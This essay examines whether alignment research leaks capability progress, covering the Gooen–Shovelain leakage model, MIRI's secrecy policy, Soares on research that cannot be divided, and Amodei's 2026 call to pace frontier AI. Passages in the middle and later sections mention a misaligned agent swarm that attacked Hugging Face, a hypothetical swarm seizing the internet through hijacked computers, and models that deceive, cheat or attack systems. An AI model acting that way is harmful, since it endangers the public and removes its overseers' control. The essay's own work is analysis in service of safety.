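In his 2011 list of open problems, Luke Muehlhauser asked which of them were safe to discuss in public. People were then debating whether a scientist should publish his discovery of a virus that could kill half of humanity, and Muehlhauser thought such choices were especially hard in AI research. He expected most work on safe designs, such as better theories of reasoning and decision, to bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and to make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. But it seemed that nobody could build friendly AI without that work, so if researchers avoided it, only unfriendly AI would be possible.

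The same worry applies to research on alignment with unlimited computing power. A program that nobody can run is harmless, but its ideas could help somebody build an unaligned machine that does run. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. The principle is hard to apply when the same research advances both kinds of technology.

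### How much can alignment research give away?

In 2015 Gooen and Shovelain turned the problem into arithmetic. They write F for the amount of research that still separates people from a friendly AI, and G for the amount that separates them from any AGI. They don't define the units precisely, but assume that one can compare them directly. The friendliness ratio, f, is F/G. A project's leakage ratio is the amount of AGI research it produces for each unit of alignment research. The project improves the odds only if

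leakage ratio < G/F

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 units of research remain to AGI and 50 to alignment, so the limit is 2 units of AGI research leaked per unit of alignment research. A project that leaks 3 units per unit of alignment research completes the 100 units needed for AGI after only about 33 units of alignment research, and an unaligned AGI comes first. A project that leaks 1 unit finishes all 50 units of alignment research while 50 units of AGI research remain.

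Gooen and Shovelain were less hopeful, because they expected alignment to need more research than AGI. In one of their examples, friendly AI needs 2,000 more units of research and AGI needs 200, so a project helps only if it leaks less than 0.1 units of AGI research for each unit of alignment research. Of their three imaginary projects, a mathematics paper leaks 0.09 and technical advocacy for friendly AI leaks 0.07, so both help. The third, a rat simulation, leaks 0.17 and does harm, even though it produces about six times as much alignment research as AGI research. If it produced 60 units of alignment research and 10 of AGI research, 1,940 and 190 units would remain, and the friendliness ratio, which divides the first number by the second, would rise from 10 to 10.2.

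Their second model adds everyone else. Other people go on producing AGI research every year, whatever the project does. For friendly AI to come first, the yearly amounts must satisfy

Fᵢ + Fₑ > f × (Gᵢ + Gₑ)

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the alignment and AGI research done inside the project, and Fₑ and Gₑ are the amounts done outside it. In the invented example, f is 0.5. Suppose outsiders produce 10 units of AGI research a year and no alignment research.

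| Project's alignment research per year | Years to finish 50 units | Outsiders' AGI research in that time | Limit on the project's leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 10 | 100 units | 0 |
| 10 units | 5 | 50 units | 1 |
| 25 units | 2 | 20 units | 1.6 |

The slowest project can only tie with the outsiders, even if it leaks nothing. A theorist who worries about leaks therefore also has to consider speed, and secrecy that slows the work can do more harm than the leaks it prevents.

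The model can't be used as evidence against building capable AI first, because it assumes that order is a failure. People who want to finish alignment first can use it to work out how careful and how quick they have to be, but nobody knows the numbers it requires. Gooen and Shovelain left it to others to estimate them, and a researcher who likes a project can usually find figures that justify it.

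### Taylor's two stages

Jessica Taylor replied that most of the leakage would come in the second of two stages. In the first stage, theorists would reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem, leaving a design whose missing parts a capable AI could supply. She expected this to take less research than AGI itself and to leak little, since it is mostly philosophy and mathematics. In the second stage, researchers would have to build the capabilities the design needs. That work is AGI research, so she thought people would almost certainly be able to build an unfriendly AI before a friendly one.

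Suppose an unaligned AGI takes 100 units of capability research and the aligned design takes 120, because it also has to predict human judgements well. By the end of the first stage, the theorists have revealed 10 units. The builders then have to get from 10 to 120, passing 100 on the way. If they produce 20 units a year, they will be able to build the unaligned AGI a year before they can build the aligned one, however careful the theorists were.

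Taylor concluded that developers should do the second stage in secret, and should limit how long the capabilities are available and how many people have them. One of the model's two creators replied that these would be the most dangerous secrets of all time, and doubted that anyone could keep them for more than about 20 years. He thought alignment research was more likely to finish first than a private group was to reach AGI and hide it until it was ready, though he considered both unlikely.

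Developers have since made much progress on the second stage without waiting for the first. Companies compete openly to build more capable systems, but the reduction Taylor hoped for does not exist. This is worse than her plan in one way, because many people already have the capabilities she wanted to keep in few hands. But a successful reduction would also be more useful today than in 2015. Some of the missing parts, such as a good predictor of what people would say, now exist in rough form, and theorists have much less left to reveal.

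### Does the first AGI settle the outcome?

Gooen and Shovelain list five assumptions. Some fixed amount of research leads to an unfriendly AGI, and another fixed amount leads to a friendly one. The amount people reach first determines which kind of AGI they get. Research proceeds at fairly constant rates, and work inside the project and work outside it do not affect each other's rates.

The third assumption matters most. In the comments, one of the two calls it the paper's "most controversial, and hopefully false" assumption, and accepts that the model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work on an AGI as it develops. Jacob Cannell's plan to raise a population of childlike AIs and keep the safest ones depends on having that time. So does "alignment escape velocity," an idea named by a reader of a later essay by Soares. Developers would need only alignment methods good enough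 for their current systems. They would use those systems to improve the methods, and build the next generation once the methods were ready.

Another commenter on the 2015 post thought the important questions were how quickly and how far an AI could improve itself. The commenter considered it plainly unrealistic that an AI could, within moments, become able to destroy the world. But an AI that took weeks, months or even years to become dangerous could still be too fast if people needed that long to examine its goals.

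Developers could still switch off and retrain the systems that misbehaved in 2026, but that is weak evidence that they could do the same with more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, considers a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove. People might survive that and still find the next mistake harder to undo. If people lose control gradually, no single AGI decides the outcome. Alignment still has to stay ahead of capability at each step, so Gooen and Shovelain's comparison of the two rates is still useful.

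Recent evidence goes against the assumption of constant rates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In the invented example, if outsiders double their output to 20 units a year, the limit on leakage for the project in the middle row falls from 1 to 0.

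Amodei's essay is also an argument against the last assumption. He says that current models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, so some people's capability research speeds up other people's alignment research. If the outsiders' work let the slowest project in the table produce 5 extra units of alignment a year, that project would do as well as the middle one. Anyone who favours building first has to claim that this effect is large and that the lessons come soon enough to use.

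### Is a recipe that nobody can run dangerous to publish?

Leaked results matter only if they reach the people who will eventually build AGI. Gooen and Shovelain therefore suggest that safety groups could share risky results among themselves, and note that little may leak if safety and AGI researchers read different literature. A design for AGI that requires unlimited computing power seems especially safe, since readers would still have to find a way to run it.

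AIXI has been public since 2000. It encouraged some people who went on to build AI, but the methods behind today's systems came from elsewhere. MIRI checked logical induction for danger before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to. Two harmless cases don't prove that the next will be harmless, and an idea can influence people who never cite it. Still, these cases suggest that publishing theories of this kind does very little to help people build AGI.

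In 2018 MIRI nevertheless decided to keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Soares explained the policy in *2018 update: our new research directions* with two comparisons. The first was to interval arithmetic, which returns a lower and an upper limit where ordinary computer arithmetic returns a single number that may be slightly wrong. For example, if a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This shows how large the error could be, but never makes calculations faster. If a theory of alignment were like this, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible.

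The other comparison was with probability theory, which cannot classify pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still think in its terms. A good theory of how to aim a powerful optimiser might have similar effects on capability. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of theory MIRI would find.

Soares had other reasons that did not depend on leaks being likely. Researchers who felt they had to check each idea for danger before sharing it with a colleague tended to avoid having ideas at all, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. But he expected substantial drawbacks too, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get criticism from researchers elsewhere.

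The secrecy policy mainly protected work quite different from AIXI. MIRI was writing software and looking for a new basis for optimisation that would be as widely useful as gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, but easier to understand and align. Success could have greatly helped people building unaligned AI, so caution made more sense than it would for a program that needs a hypercomputer. MIRI gave up on that line of work in 2020. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, or whether open criticism would have exposed the difficulties sooner.

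Soares also said that secrecy would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because a new theory would have little time to influence capability research and would mainly affect the safety of systems people were already building. He didn't want to rely on this argument in 2018 because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left. With today's systems, the argument is a much better reason for theorists to publish. It applies better to theories of ideal agents than to a discovery that makes training cheaper, which companies could use immediately.

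### Research that more people cannot hurry

Taylor also objected to the 2015 model because some advances depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers in a given year brings smaller and smaller gains. Soares (2022) based his argument in *A note about differential technological development* on the same point. He was answering people who say their research advances capabilities but advances alignment more.

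Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people can't speed up any of them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI two years closer. By Gooen and Shovelain's test, the project looks excellent, because it removes 90% of the remaining alignment work and only about 8% of the remaining time. But AGI now arrives after 24 years, a year before the four long pieces can be finished.

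Soares thinks many people can share the work of observing how AI systems behave, but that theoretical work is much harder to divide. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks required somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Sometimes a field may even have to wait for a new generation, who learn the flawed concepts young enough to replace them. He has also noticed that talented newcomers to alignment usually start their own research directions, so having four times as many people doesn't get any one project done in a quarter of the time.

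Supporters of building AGI first expect alignment to attract a lot of money and talent once people can see a misaligned machine. Soares doubts that much time would be left by then, because several groups would make the same discoveries and none could keep them secure. Even if there were more time, the new researchers could only speed up the parts of the work that can be divided among them.

His argument also makes him more willing to accept the risk that theoretical work might advance capabilities. He would like more people to work on agent foundations, provided that they don't publish large advances likely to bring AGI closer. He thinks such work would advance capabilities only if it were so successful that it also helped alignment a great deal. He adds that if unusual research shortens the time to AGI at all, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot.

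The 25-year figure is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. One reader pointed out that building AGI may have long indivisible parts too. If so, work that speeds up only the divisible parts of capability research would not bring AGI closer. Another reader argued that theory is almost uniquely hard to divide, whereas engineers can divide their work, citing the rapid progress of technology in wartime. A third answered that engineers can help only after somebody has worked out what to build, and that nobody has done so for alignment.

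Experimental research can also involve work that must be done step by step, and some of it can't start early. One reader gave the example of image-recognition networks. People can mostly make sense of the patterns that a large network trained on photographs has learned to detect, but not those learned by a small network trained on handwritten digits. Somebody who studies such patterns may need years of step-by-step work that can't begin until the larger network exists, so postponing capable AI also postpones that work.

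Capable AI might also shorten the long pieces themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that technological progress is limited by research effort or the means of dividing and coordinating it, whichever is scarcer, and gives teams of AI agents as an example of such means. Agents may also think faster than people. If an AI could do 20 of the 25 years of work at ten times human speed, that part would take two years, and people would need another five for the rest. The total would fall to seven years, most of it spent on the part that people must do. In agent foundations, that part probably includes choosing the right definitions. AI also speeds up capability research, so theorists gain on it only if their work speeds up more.

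### What the 2026 slowdown could buy

In his September essay, Amodei called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He did not want anyone to stop training models. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported him. President Trump rejected the proposal, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China.

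Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive, cheat or attack computer systems in any serious way. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology on bacteria. Now he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who accepts Soares's argument would disagree about 2023, because a theorist working on a 25-year problem could have used a pause then just as well as a later one. Whether a pause comes too early therefore depends on the research people want to do during it.

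According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), Amodei expects companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on aligning models with human values, study the models' internals, and test them for longer. All of this work starts from the systems companies already have, and none of it involves theories of ideal agents.

The steps that followed were small. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models' capabilities. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The wait has a different purpose from holding back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build a better one.

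The proposal is close to differential technological development in practice. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), Amodei wants a law imposing an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research. In the 2015 model's terms, these moves increase alignment research and reduce AGI research within the same company. But much of the work may go into security and monitoring, which make a dangerous system easier to contain without showing how to align it.

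Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the lower half of what Amodei hoped to gain. These totals assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length, but developers could keep working with the previous model.

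Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He does not believe a year or two would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with help from AI. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a disagreement about what alignment requires, and says Amodei has to believe that careful operation and moderate caution are enough.

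A slowdown helps the slowest projects most. In the table above, if outsiders halve their output to 5 units of AGI research a year, the limit on leakage rises only from 1.6 to 1.8 for the fastest project. For the slowest, it rises from 0 to 1, which makes it possible for that project to win. But an extra year or two would let theorists finish a 25-year project only if they were already that close to finishing, and nothing in the record of agent foundations suggests that they are.

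That record gives some idea of what they could do instead. MIRI published logical induction three years after it made technical research its main work. Extending the theorem on cooperating programs from unlimited to limited computing power took five years. Theorists needed twelve years to get from the Löbian obstacle to the first basic results on trust for agents that maximise expected utility. These were small teams without AI that could prove hard theorems, so a larger effort might go faster. Two years of work could plausibly produce one more result like logical induction and perhaps settle some of the questions that theorists have already stated exactly, but it would be optimistic to expect a complete theory.

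Amodei's plan also gives theorists more immediate work. He would rather limit capability than computing power, by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he gives no values for these thresholds. Someone would have to decide how much safety is equivalent to a given gain in capability, a comparison that Gooen and Shovelain took for granted when they used undefined units. Theorists could help by working out when good behaviour in one model is evidence about a more capable one. They could start with the Alignment Research Center's attempt to predict a network's rare failures from its internal structure, which they can already test on small networks.
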